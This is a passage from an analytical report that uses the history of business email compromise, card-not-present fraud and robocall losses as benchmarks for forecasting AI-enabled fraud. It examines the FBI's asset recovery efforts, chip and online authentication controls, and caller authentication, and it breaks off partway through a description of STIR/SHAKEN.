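Combining the two kinds of figure in one series would badly distort a forecast. Losses would appear to rise about 1,750%, from $675 million in 2017 to $12.5 billion in 2018, and then fall 86% in 2019. The same mistake could affect forecasts of AI-enabled fraud, since companies and police forces may publish attempted, worldwide or cumulative losses alongside annual ones.

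### Why losses levelled off

The FBI's response to BEC was the Recovery Asset Team, which IC3 set up in February 2018. When a victim reports a transfer quickly and gives the account details, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. In its first year it recovered $192 million, 75% of the money it pursued, according to CPO Magazine. It recovered $305 million of $384 million (79%) in 2019, and froze $433 million of $591 million (73%) in 2022 and $679 million of $1,164 million (58%) in 2025.

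Freezing one account can also stop later thefts. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. The next month a city government in Oregon lost over $6 million to BEC, and the team traced the money to the same account. The earlier freeze had put the bank on alert, and the city's bank recalled the wire. The account's owner was also a scam victim, who was following instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong.

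Still, the team's work can't account for much of the slowdown. BEC losses nearly doubled in the year the team opened and rose by 36% in the next. If IC3's loss figures leave out the money the team froze, adding it back changes annual growth from 16% to 15% for 2019 to 2022, and from 3.6% to 5.5% for 2022 to 2025. The 5.5% is too high, because the 2025 total for frozen money includes many technical-support and account-takeover cases. The team could also have discouraged offenders by making BEC less profitable, but the money it froze in 2019 and 2022 equalled only about a sixth of reported BEC losses.

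Firms' own payment checks are a more promising explanation. The FBI advises firms to confirm any change of bank details by phone, using a number they already have. Its 2022 report described offenders imitating the phone numbers of real businesses to confirm false bank details, which suggests that enough firms were making these calls to prevent some thefts. There is stronger evidence from Britain, where redirection scams, the nearest equivalent to BEC, halved between 2021 and 2025 while banks were checking names against accounts. IC3 doesn't publish how many American firms make such checks, so it is hard to say how much of the levelling they explain.

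Email authentication, which lets a receiving server check whether a message came from the domain in its address, probably explains less. It can stop an offender from forging a company's exact address, but not from using a hacked account or a similar-looking domain, and hacked accounts are central to the FBI's definition of BEC. IC3 doesn't divide BEC losses by method, so nobody can use its figures to test whether forged addresses became less common.

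Firms may also have become less willing to report. Between 2022 and 2025, total losses reported to IC3 doubled, while reported BEC losses rose by 11%. If actual BEC losses kept pace with the total, the share of them reported to IC3 must have fallen by about 45% relative to the share for other crimes (1.11 ÷ 2.03 = 0.55). That drop seems too large for reporting fatigue alone to explain, especially as BEC complaints rose over the period.

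BEC losses rose by 11% between 2022 and 2025, but American consumer prices rose by about 10%, so losses barely grew in real terms.

Changes in how the FBI sorts complaints could matter more. In 2022 one complaint could count under several crime types, but now each counts under only one. The FBI also merged phishing with spoofing, which covers forged email addresses and phone numbers. Losses in that combined group fell from $160 million in 2022 to $19 million in 2023, and real-estate losses fell from $397 million to $145 million. BEC losses rose by $204 million in the same year. Some losses from house purchases that offenders hijacked by email may have moved into the BEC count, which would make the real trend even flatter. Combined BEC and real-estate losses grew 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2025 ((3,322 ÷ 3,139)^(1/3) − 1).

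Offenders could instead have moved to investment scams. Losses to these scams rose 127% to $3.31 billion in 2022, overtaking BEC losses. The timing fits, since investment losses were only $336 million in 2020, when BEC growth first stalled. But BEC complaints rose slightly in 2021 and 2022 while investment complaints more than tripled, so existing BEC offenders don't seem to have left in large numbers. There is also no sign that the Southeast Asian groups behind most cryptocurrency investment scams previously specialised in BEC. New offenders who would have taken up BEC a few years earlier may have chosen investment scams instead, but IC3's figures can't confirm that.

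### Has AI restarted the growth?

If a lack of fluent writing had been holding BEC back, losses should have grown faster after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They grew by 14% in 2022, nearly all of it before the release, then rose by 7% in 2023, fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) says BEC "continued to surge over the last three years", but losses in 2025 were only 3.4% higher than in 2023.

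The number of complaints gives slightly more support to an AI effect. It barely changed in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 16% in 2025, while losses per complaint fell by 5%. One would expect more thefts of smaller sums if AI made it worthwhile to write to smaller firms that offenders used to ignore. However, IC3 complaints of all kinds rose by 17% that year, so BEC complaints grew at about the same rate as the total. Complaints about investment scams rose by 52%, and those about government impersonation rose by 87%.

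BEC losses also remain far below the path to Deloitte's aggressive scenario for email fraud, and complaints that mention AI made up only about 1% of the 2025 total. AI could still have added to BEC losses if they would otherwise have fallen, as British redirection losses did by 42% between 2022 and 2025. But offenders in Britain had the same AI tools, so the gap between the two countries can't measure what AI added. It more likely reflects differences in how banks and firms check payments. If so, the next rise in BEC losses could come from offenders getting round those checks, with or without AI.

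## Card-not-present fraud: whether controls reduced fraud or moved it

Card fraud gives a cleaner test of controls than business email compromise, where nobody can date when firms' payment checks began to slow the fraud. With cards, defenders changed the rules at known times. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2006, American shops had a financial reason to accept chips from October 2015, and European law now requires an extra check on many online card payments. Card-not-present (CNP) fraud is also the best recorded of the three earlier frauds, because the banks and card networks that handle the payments keep the figures themselves.

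### What a chip protects

A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data every time, so anyone who copies that data onto a blank card has a working duplicate. A chip also holds a secret key. Constellation Research's *Calling for a uniform approach to card fraud* explains that the chip signs the card's data with this key and the shop's terminal verifies the signature. A counterfeiter can't produce a valid signature without getting the key out of the chip.

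Chip and PIN does not protect a purchase on a website, where anyone who has a card number and expiry date can use them, just as anyone with a copied magnetic stripe could use it in a shop. The payments industry knew this while British banks were still moving to chip and PIN, when Finextra's *Apacs issues guidance as card not present fraud leaps* reported growing concern that gangs would put more effort into card-not-present fraud.

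Chips also left gaps in face-to-face payments. Banks kept the magnetic stripe on their cards, so a copied stripe still worked in countries whose terminals read only stripes. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) argue in *EMV*, an article named after the chip standard, that card forgery became easier once shops began accepting PINs, because thieves need the PIN to draw cash with a forged card. Terminals also still handled card numbers and expiry dates unencrypted, so hackers could steal them from a shop's systems.

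### Britain before and after chip and PIN

The figures for 2004 to 2008 come from APACS, then the British payments association, as printed in Electronic Payments International. Those from 2016 come from UK Finance. All are in millions of pounds.

| Year | CNP | Counterfeit | Lost or stolen | Card ID theft | Stolen in the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150.8 | 129.7 | 114.4 | 36.9 | 72.9 | 504.8 |
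| 2005 | 183.2 | 96.8 | 89.0 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 439.4 |
| 2006 | 212.7 | 98.6 | 68.5 | 31.9 | 15.4 | 427.0 |
| 2007 | 290.5 | 144.3 | 56.2 | 34.1 | 10.2 | 535.2 |
| 2008 | 328.4 | 169.8 | 54.1 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 609.9 |
| 2016 | 432.3 | 36.9 | 96.3 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 618.1 |
| 2017 | 408.4 | 24.2 | 92.9 | 29.8 | 10.2 | 565.4 |
| 2018 | 506.4 | 16.3 | 95.1 | 47.3 | 6.3 | 671.4 |
| 2019 | 470.2 | 12.8 | 94.8 | 37.7 | 5.2 | 620.6 |
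| 2020 | 452.6 | 8.7 | 78.9 | 29.7 | 4.4 | 574.2 |
| 2021 | 412.5 | 4.7 | 77.2 | 26.3 | 3.9 | 524.5 |
| 2022 | 395.7 | 4.7 | 100.2 | 51.7 | 4.0 | 556.3 |
| 2023 | 360.5 | 4.7 | 104.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 551.3 |
| 2024 | 412.5 | 3.9 | 111.7 | 61.5 | 3.0 | 592.5 |
| 2025 | 423.5 | 4.7 | 109.8 | 54.0 | 2.8 | 594.9 |

Using 2004 as the baseline makes chip and PIN look more effective than it was. Banks were posting about 200,000 new cards a day, and losses on cards stolen in the post rose 63% that year to £72.9 million, according to The Register (2005). *Turning Point for Credit Card Fraud?* (Daily Research News Online, 2004) put total card fraud in 2003 at only £402.4 million and cited a forecast by the research firm Datamonitor that the completed rollout would bring further falls in 2005. Losses did fall in 2005 and 2006, but by 2008 they were 52% above the 2003 level.

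The change in losses since 2004 looks very different after two years and after four.

| Change in losses | 2004 to 2006 | 2006 to 2008 | 2004 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | +£61.9m | +£115.7m | +£177.6m |
| Counterfeit | −£31.1m | +£71.2m | +£40.1m |
| Lost or stolen | −£45.9m | −£14.4m | −£60.3m |
| Stolen in the post | −£57.5m | −£5.2m | −£62.7m |
| Card ID theft | −£5.0m | +£15.5m | +£10.5m |
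| Total | −£77.8m | +£182.9m | +£105.1m |

The early gains from chip and PIN had gone by early 2009. Two years before, the rollout had looked like a clear success, because every type of fraud except CNP had fallen and the rise in CNP losses equalled only 44% of those falls (61.9 ÷ 139.5). Counterfeit losses then rose above their level before the rollout, because criminals were using copies of British cards in countries without chip and PIN. *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (The Global Treasurer, 2009) reports that losses abroad nearly doubled in two years.

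Card-not-present (CNP) fraud was already growing fast before chip and PIN, so it is less certain than the usual account suggests that the chips pushed offenders online. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) compare the chip standard to bulldozing a floodplain, which fits the counterfeiting abroad better than it fits CNP fraud. CNP losses rose about fourfold between 2000 and 2007, according to APACS figures in American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*. That implies losses of roughly £73 million in 2000 (290.5 ÷ 4) and growth of about 20% a year from 2000 to 2004 ((150.8 ÷ 73)^(1/4) − 1), compared with 21% a year from 2004 to 2008. "Fourfold" is rounded, so the earlier rate could be a few points higher or lower, but there is no sign of a sharp acceleration when the chips arrived. Much of the rise after 2004 would probably have happened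 anyway as people shopped online.

Growth at that pace did not last. Total card fraud fell to £340.9 million in 2011, 44% below 2008, then rose to £479 million in 2014 and £618 million in 2016, according to Professional Security. CNP losses almost certainly fell too, since they had been £328.4 million in 2008, nearly as much as all card fraud in 2011. They peaked in 2018 and were 16% below that peak in 2025. From 2008 to 2025, CNP losses grew an average of 1.5% a year ((423.5 ÷ 328.4)^(1/17) − 1). A forecaster in 2008 who extended the previous four years' growth would have expected about £9 billion in 2025.

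Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £169.8 million in 2008 to £4.7 million in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to the spread of chips around the world. Counterfeiting therefore moved abroad only until other countries adopted chips too.

The United States was the last large market to switch from magnetic stripes to chip cards. As American shops began switching, counterfeit fraud on Australian cards fell 10% within Australia but rose 77% overseas. AusPayNet's *Australian payments fraud details and data 2016* (2018) attributes most of the overseas rise to criminals rushing to use fake cards at American shops before the stripe stopped working there. A control that criminals can anticipate may therefore briefly increase the fraud it is meant to stop.

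### The American switch

From 1 October 2015, the card networks made American shops that had not upgraded their card readers liable for fraud in their stores (Fortune, 2015). The share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

For the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) collected fraud figures from the card networks for both years. Their "remote" category is close to card-not-present fraud.

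| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.41 billion |
| In-person fraud per $100 spent | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents | −23% |
| Remote fraud per $100 spent | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents | +21% |
| All card fraud per $100 spent | 13.6 cents | 13.5 cents | −1% |

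Remote fraud rose by 1.5 times as much as in-person fraud fell, so displacement can't explain all of the rise. Some of it came from people spending more online. Dividing the losses by the fraud rates gives remote spending of about $2.2 trillion in 2015 and $2.44 trillion in 2016. If the remote fraud rate had stayed at its 2015 level, remote losses would have reached $3.77 billion in 2016, but they were $0.80 billion higher. The same calculation for in-person payments gives expected losses of $3.79 billion, and actual losses were $0.88 billion lower.

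On these numbers, about nine-tenths of the fraud that chips prevented in shops reappeared online (0.80 ÷ 0.88). This assumes that fraud rates would otherwise have stayed level, but they had been rising. A separate survey of banks by the same researchers found that card fraud, including cash withdrawals, grew from $3.95 billion in 2012 to $6.46 billion in 2015, or 18% a year ((6.46 ÷ 3.95)^(1/3) − 1). In the first year after the liability shift, card fraud grew by only 6%. If it would otherwise have kept growing at 18%, chips prevented a good deal of fraud that didn't move elsewhere. Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited inferences, and in 2016 nearly three-quarters of in-person spending still didn't use a chip.

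### What to divide by

Fraud losses can rise while the fraud rate falls, as happened with British card-not-present fraud from 2000 to 2007. Losses rose about fourfold, while online sales rose almost tenfold, from £3.5 billion to £34 billion.

| | 2000 | 2007 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNP losses | about £73 million | £290.5 million | 22% |
| Online sales | £3.5 billion | £34 billion | 38% |
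| CNP losses per £100 of online sales | about £2.07 | £0.85 | −12% |

According to APACS figures, card-not-present fraud losses quadrupled, but they fell by more than half relative to online spending.

The falling rate is flawed because CNP losses include fraud on telephone and mail orders, but online sales exclude those orders, which must have made up a far larger share of remote shopping in 2000 than in 2007. If, for illustration, phone and mail sales were £10 billion in both years, remote sales would have grown from £13.5 billion to £44 billion, and losses per £100 would have risen from 54p to 66p. The rate would have stayed the same if phone and mail sales were about £6.7 billion a year, because (34 + 6.7) ÷ (3.5 + 6.7) is about 4, the same as the growth in losses. If phone and mail sales were higher than that, CNP losses per pound spent rose.

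Later figures for fraud and spending cover more nearly the same purchases. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK E-commerce Fraud Jumps 18% in 2016* reports that fraud on British online card purchases rose 18% that year to nearly £309 million, while card spending also rose 18%, to £248 billion. The £248 billion is presumably online spending, since UK Finance's ratio of fraud to turnover implies total card spending of about £736 billion that year (£618.1 million ÷ 0.084%). Fraud therefore stayed at about 12p per £100 spent online.

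The last ten years of British data give yet another set of answers.

| CNP fraud in Britain | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 | +122% |
| Money lost | £432.3 million | £423.5 million | −2% |
| Money lost per £100 of all card spending | 5.9p | 4.1p | −31% |
| Money lost per case | £301 | £132 | −56% |

The third row is CNP fraud's share of card losses multiplied by UK Finance's ratio of fraud to turnover. It uses all card spending because UK Finance's fraud report gives no figure for online spending. If the online share of spending grew, the rate per £100 spent online fell by more than 31%.

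The rate is useful for forecasting losses because it separates how much people will spend online, which others already forecast, from how much of each pound offenders will take. A similar rate is much harder to calculate for the frauds where AI seems most useful. Nobody records total legitimate payments to new romantic partners, and even for investment scams it isn't obvious whether to divide losses by all investments, cryptocurrency purchases or the number of people online. Forecasts of AI-enabled fraud therefore mostly use raw losses, the measure that made CNP fraud look worst.

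### Checking the customer online

Banks responded to stolen card numbers by asking online shoppers for something a thief would not have. At checkout, their system, 3-D Secure, sends details of the purchase from the shop through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank either approves the shopper based on what it already knows or asks for proof of identity. The shop then attaches the result to its payment request. When a purchase passes this check, liability for fraud normally moves from the shop to the card issuer, which gives shops a reason to use the system.

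Early versions, sold as Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode, usually asked for a fixed password. Shops could choose whether to join. IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent* reports that when APACS published the 2008 figures, it was still encouraging retailers and cardholders to sign up.

European law made strong customer authentication compulsory. It requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and payee, so a thief can't reuse it for another purchase. The rule took effect in the European Union in September 2019, but regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020. British regulators began enforcing it for online shopping in March 2022.

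Banks and other payment providers may skip the check for small payments, recurring payments, payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and remote payments the provider has assessed as low-risk. A provider that uses an exemption becomes liable for unauthorised payments. The rule does not cover orders by post or phone, or payments that the shop starts under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription.

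The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which uses data from payment providers across the European Economic Area, puts fraud on cards issued there at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of card spending. Remote card payments lost 0.091% of their value to fraud, 13 times the in-person rate of 0.007%. They made up about 28% of card spending and 83% of card fraud.

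Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it, and three times the rate when the shop's payment provider was outside the area, where the law may not require the check. This is good evidence that the check helps, but it doesn't measure by how much. Providers exempt some payments partly because they look safe, while payments outside the rule may be riskier for other reasons. For example, credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it. The EBA and ECB explain that providers apply the check to larger and riskier transfers and exempt safe ones, such as customers' transfers between their own accounts.

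Comparing the same payments before and after the rule would be better, but the figures cover the whole area only from the first half of 2022, after the deadline. The card fraud rate has not clearly fallen since then. It was 0.026% in that half-year, peaked at 0.034% and was 0.031% in the second half of 2024.

British figures do cover the deadline. CNP losses fell 13% between 2021 and 2023, from £412.5 million to £360.5 million, and cases fell 12%. Losses then rose 17% over the next two years, passing their 2021 level, and cases rose 50%. The consumer group Which? wrote that online security checks had "briefly deterred" card fraudsters.

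UK Finance credits the checks with reducing the average loss per case, but most of the reduction came before regulators enforced the rule. The average fell from £301 in 2016 to £170 in 2021, stayed at about that level until 2023, then dropped to £132 by 2025. Some banks introduced the checks before the deadline, which may explain part of the early fall. Thefts have recently become more numerous and smaller, as one would expect if offenders were choosing purchases small enough to avoid a check. The EBA and ECB suspect the same is happening in Europe.

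The growing share of card fraud that British banks report stopping is a further sign that controls worked. Attempted card fraud, measured as losses plus the fraud banks say they prevented, rose 20%, from £1,604 million in 2016 to £1,928 million in 2025. Losses fell 4% because the share stopped rose from 61% to 69%. The prevented total is less certain than the losses, since nobody can confirm that every blocked payment was fraudulent.

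### From stolen cards to deceived customers

Strong authentication relies on the customer to help stop fraud, so it fails when an offender persuades the customer to help them instead, for example by disclosing a one-time passcode. UK Finance says offenders use these codes to make single purchases or to register the card in a digital wallet. The bank still records the loss as unauthorised, because someone else made the payment. The CNP series therefore already includes some losses from deception, but UK Finance doesn't say what share.

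If the customer makes the payment personally, the loss moves to another category. In Europe, cases in which the offender manipulated the payer rose from 65% of the value of credit-transfer fraud in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud rose 24%, to €2.5 billion, so manipulation losses grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly. Card fraud rose by only 4%. Manipulation losses account for roughly nine-tenths of the €602 million rise in all European payment fraud. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that new measures are needed against the manipulation of payers.

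British losses showed the same shift between 2020 and 2025. Unauthorised fraud of all kinds fell by £80.4 million, to £703.4 million, while APP fraud rose by £155.7 million.

These figures show that the mix of fraud changed, but not that the same offenders switched. Buying stolen card numbers and courting a victim for weeks take different skills, and investment scams grew quickly in countries with and without strict card checks. In Britain, CNP fraud and APP fraud both rose from 2023 to 2025, which one wouldn't expect if offenders were leaving one for the other. New offenders may have found deception more rewarding, as they may have done when business email compromise stopped growing.

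The change also affects how well the statistics record fraud. British banks almost always refund CNP fraud, so cardholders have a strong reason to report it, and the bank records the refund. Recorded CNP losses were £423.5 million in 2025, although the shop rather than the bank may end up paying. APP victims have a weaker claim to a refund, and banks returned 61% of their losses.

The gap is wider in the rest of Europe. Customers bore about 38% of reported card losses in 2024, so banks, shops' payment providers and others absorbed about €820 million of €1,329 million. Customers bore about 85% of credit transfer losses, so the others absorbed only about €330 million of €2,200 million. The share of card losses that customers bear ranges from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others.

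Even well-counted fraud figures are revised. UK Finance first put unauthorised losses for 2024 at £722 million, a 2% rise, according to MoneyAge's *Over £1.1bn stolen through fraud in 2024*. A year later, the figure for 2024 was £744.2 million, a 5% rise.

The American figures have a larger gap. Gerdes and colleagues counted only payments that a third party made without the account holder's permission, so they left out cardholders who paid after a phishing message and account holders who sent transfers to scammers. If American offenders had responded to chips by deceiving people into paying, the study would have recorded a fall in fraud.

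## Robocalls: whether cheaper contact meant larger losses

Of the three earlier frauds, robocalls most resemble what AI offers offenders, because software took over work that people used to do. Losses did not follow the number of calls, as they should have if cheap contact were enough to produce them. Americans received about as many robocalls in 2025 as in 2021, but they reported losing 60% more money to frauds that began with a phone call.

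### How calls became almost free

Telephone scammers once needed a phone line for every caller, a person to dial and, if they called from abroad, an expensive international connection. With internet telephony, a caller's software can send thousands of calls at once, as data, to an internet-phone company that connects them to the ordinary phone network. Distance hardly affects the price. These companies usually charge by the second of connected time, so a call nobody answers costs little or nothing.

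Caller-ID spoofing, which means displaying a false number, makes each call more productive because people are more likely to answer a number that looks local. For decades the phone network displayed whatever number the caller's equipment supplied, and internet software lets the caller enter any number. Changing the number every few calls also gets around blocklists and makes the caller harder to trace.

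The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, found that one car-warranty campaign made more than five billion robocalls in three months of 2021, using over a million phone numbers. That equals about two-fifths of the robocalls Americans received in an average quarter that year, though many of the campaign's calls probably never reached a phone. People who responded to the recording spoke to a live "warranty specialist".

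To illustrate what automation did and didn't change, suppose one call in 500 leads to a conversation, and each conversation costs $5 in operator time.

| | Person dials | Software dials | Calls are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $0.40 | $0.002 | $0 |
| Cost of 500 calls | $200 | $1 | $0 |
| Cost of the conversation | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Total per conversation | $205 | $6 | $5 |

Automatic dialling cuts the cost of a conversation by 97%, but making the calls free saves only one more dollar. After that, the offender's main expense is talking to people who never pay, the problem Herley described. On these numbers, cheaper dialling would cause one large rise in fraud and then very little more.

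### Calls, complaints and dollars

YouMail's index began too late to cover the whole rise in robocalls. The company estimated about 30 billion robocalls in each of 2016 and 2017 and about 48 billion in 2018. The total peaked at 58.5 billion in 2019, fell to 45.9 billion in 2020 and was 52.5 billion in 2025, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received 52.5 Billion Robocalls in 2025* (2026). The 2024 total was nearly 200 calls for every American adult (Telecompetitor, *Robocalls Numbered 52.8B in 2024, 4% Less than 2023*).

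YouMail extrapolates its national robocall total from calls to its users, who have well over 20 million phone numbers, according to its *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025*. People who install a call-blocking app may get more robocalls than average, so the total could be too high. The trend is more reliable, as long as the mix of users stays about the same.

In January 2026, nearly 2.2 billion of just under 3.9 billion robocalls, or about 56%, were telemarketing or scams, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocalls drop month over month and year over year in January*. Scams alone must be a smaller share. Summaries of the index often omit this distinction. AARP, the American association for older people, describes the totals of 58.5 billion and 52.5 billion as "scam calls". ScamVerify, a company that tracks scam phone numbers, lists the same 58.5 billion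 as "unwanted" calls in 2019 and gives 29.6 billion unwanted calls for 2025. The 2019 figure includes pharmacy reminders and the 2025 figure doesn't, so comparing them would misleadingly suggest that unwanted calls had halved.

The table sets the index beside two FTC series. Do Not Call complaints come from the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) and cover fiscal years ending in September. Phone-fraud losses come from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2018* and the 2020 to 2024 editions. For 2025, they come from Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, which reprints the FTC's figures. The losses include frauds that began with a live caller.

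| Year | Robocalls | Do Not Call complaints | Phone-fraud losses | Losses per billion robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 48 billion | | $429 million | $8.9 million |
| 2020 | 45.9 billion | | $436 million | $9.5 million |
| 2021 | about 50 billion | 5.01 million | $692 million | $13.8 million |
| 2022 | about 50 billion | 3.05 million | $798 million | $16.0 million |
| 2023 | about 55 billion | 2.12 million | $850 million | $15.5 million |
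| 2024 | 52.8 billion | 2.09 million | $948 million | $18.0 million |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | 2.62 million | $1,108 million | $21.1 million |

The 2018 loss figure is not strictly comparable with later ones, because the FTC had no separate category for text messages then. The 2025 figure is probably too low, because the FTC took no reports during that year's government shutdown.

From 2020 to 2025, calls grew from 45.9 billion to 52.5 billion (2.7% a year), while phone-fraud losses grew from $436 million to $1,108 million (20.5% a year). Losses per billion calls more than doubled. A forecaster who assumed that losses would grow in proportion to calls would have predicted about $499 million for 2025 (436 × 52.5 ÷ 45.9), less than half the recorded figure.

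Complaints don't track calls well either. According to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026), robocall complaints peaked in the 2017 fiscal year, but calls nearly doubled over the next two years. In the 2025 fiscal year, robocall complaints rose 46%, from 1.10 million to 1.60 million, while YouMail's total for calendar 2025 fell about 1%. Complaints may have risen because they track unwanted calls more closely than total calls. ScamVerify's count of unwanted calls grew 15.6% in 2025, and TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* notes that complaints and YouMail's count of scam calls both jumped in July.

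Robocall volume has since fallen, and in February 2026 it was 14% lower than a year earlier, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026). If phone-fraud losses keep rising, the gap between losses and call volume will widen again.

### The same number of victims, losing more

The FTC also publishes the share of phone-fraud reports in which the person lost money. Multiplying that share by the number of reports gives a rough count of victims who reported a loss.

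| Year | Phone-fraud reports | Share with a loss | Reported victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 647,310 | 8% | 52,000 | $8,300 |
| 2020 | 383,598 | 13% | 50,000 | $8,700 |
| 2021 | 644,048 | 9% | 58,000 | $11,900 |
| 2022 | 294,659 | 17% | 50,000 | $15,900 |
| 2023 | 297,765 | 18% | 54,000 | $15,900 |
| 2024 | 284,659 | 19% | 54,000 | $17,500 |

The number of reported victims hardly changed in six years, at about one for every million robocalls, though each count could be off by several per cent because the FTC rounds the share of reports that involve a loss. The average loss doubled, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Nearly all the variation in the number of reports, including the unusually high total for 2021, came from people who lost nothing.

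The stable ratio of victims to calls is weak evidence that the number of calls determines the number of victims, since call volume varied little and some victims spoke to a live caller from the start. The ratio does show that losses from phone fraud grew because each victim lost more, as in the FBI's complaint data, and cheap dialling does not increase the loss per victim.

### Four explanations for the gap

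Complaints fell from 2021 to 2024 while the number of calls stayed level, possibly because more people ignored their phones each year. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, about eight in ten Americans said they didn't generally answer calls from unknown numbers. If more people were ignoring calls, victims per million calls should also have fallen, but they didn't. The people who stopped answering may not have been the ones who would have paid.

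**Call blocking.** YouMail's index mostly misses blocked calls, so if blocking improved, callers must have dialled more to keep the index level, and each dialled call earned them less than the table suggests. Call totals are also uncertain. The *2022 phone scam report* from Robokiller, another call-blocking company, estimated that there were 78.2 billion robocalls in 2022, over 50% more than YouMail counted. It also estimated that calls rose 8% that year, while YouMail's total barely moved. Losses rose 15%, faster than calls on either measure.

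Robokiller estimated that spam texts rose from 87.8 billion in 2021 to 225.7 billion in 2022 (157%). It suggests that scammers switched to texts partly because phone companies and regulators were concentrating on calls. That would be the kind of displacement seen in card fraud. Reported losses to frauds that began with a text rose from $131 million to $326 million (149%), so reported losses per billion spam texts were about $1.5 million in 2021 and $1.4 million in 2022.

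Text fraud is therefore the best evidence for the opposite view, that more contact does bring proportionately larger losses. Two years of one company's estimates can't establish a rule, though, and Robokiller's report gives no text volume for 2025, when losses rose again to $639 million. But the contrast with calls makes sense, because most people had already learned to distrust unknown callers, while many still read their texts. Offenders who switched to texting therefore reached less wary people.

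Losses to frauds that began on social media grew even more, from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FTC. The agency notes that offenders can choose their targets by buying the same advertising tools as legitimate firms. Complaints to Fraud.org, a consumer advice site, changed in the same direction. According to its *Top Ten Scams of 2025*, internet platforms were the first point of contact in 48% of 1,376 complaints and phone calls in 26%.

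The move to other channels explains why phone fraud became a smaller part of the total. Among losses where the victim named the contact method, the phone's share fell from 25% in 2020 to 16% in 2022 and has been about 15% since. But phone losses kept rising in dollars, which the move can't explain. Offenders seem to have added channels without giving up the phone.

A live caller who already has a person's name, bank or medical details could take more from each victim than a recording could. Some evidence is consistent with this. Live callers' share of Do Not Call complaints rose from 22% in the 2021 fiscal year to 37% in 2024, though it fell to 31% in 2025. Victims aged 80 and over, who often have savings, are the only age group that reported losing more through phone calls than through social media.

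But the average loss across all Sentinel reports with a loss roughly tripled, from about $4,100 in 2018 ($1,485 million ÷ 358,755) to $12,700 in 2024 ($12,537 million ÷ 987,520), while the average for phone fraud roughly doubled. Something common to most frauds, such as the spread of investment scams or easier cash-out through cryptocurrency, probably contributed more to the increase than any change in how callers choose their targets.

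The need for operators to take responses may have limited the number of robocalls. Calls fell by about a fifth in 2020, and ScamVerify links the drop to that year's pandemic disruption. Computers could have kept dialling through a lockdown, but call centres had sent their staff home, so there was less point in making the calls.

### What surveys by call-blocking firms find

Companies that sell protection from unwanted calls publish much higher estimates of losses than the FTC does. Truecaller, which makes a caller-ID and call-blocking app, bases its estimates on Harris Poll surveys of American adults. In small surveys, a few large answers can inflate the estimated total because each respondent represents many people.

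| Period | Truecaller's estimate | FTC phone-fraud losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to early 2022 | $39.5 billion | $692 million (2021) | 57 |
| Year to early 2024 | $25.4 billion | $850 million (2023) | 30 |

Much of the gap must come from people who never report. The FTC cites a study that found only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau. If reporters and non-reporters lost the same amounts, the $692 million would imply total losses of about $14.4 billion (692 ÷ 0.048), still well under half of Truecaller's figure. People who lose large sums probably report more often, so the true total would be lower still.

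Truecaller's 2022 estimate implied about 68 million victims with an average loss of $577, while roughly 58,000 people reported a phone loss to the FTC's Sentinel database in 2021. Truecaller's estimate therefore includes over a thousand times as many victims but only 57 times as much money, which suggests that most victims missing from the FTC's data lost small sums.

The more serious problem for forecasting is that Truecaller's estimate fell by 36% between the two periods while the FTC's rose by 23%. The FTC series is the safer guide to the trend because it is based on tens of thousands of reported losses each year, while Truecaller's estimate is based on the answers of at most a few thousand people.

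### Caller authentication

Congress responded to spoofing with the TRACED Act, which became law in December 2019. It required the FCC to make phone companies authenticate caller ID on the internet-based parts of their networks. Large companies had to start by 30 June 2021, and the FCC gave many smaller ones longer. The law also raised the penalty for intentional illegal robocalls by up to $10,000 a call and set up an official group to trace calls. Starting with the company that delivered a suspicious call, the group's staff ask each company who passed it the call until they reach the one that let it in.

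The authentication system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. It works in five steps.

1. A caller places a call, and the caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
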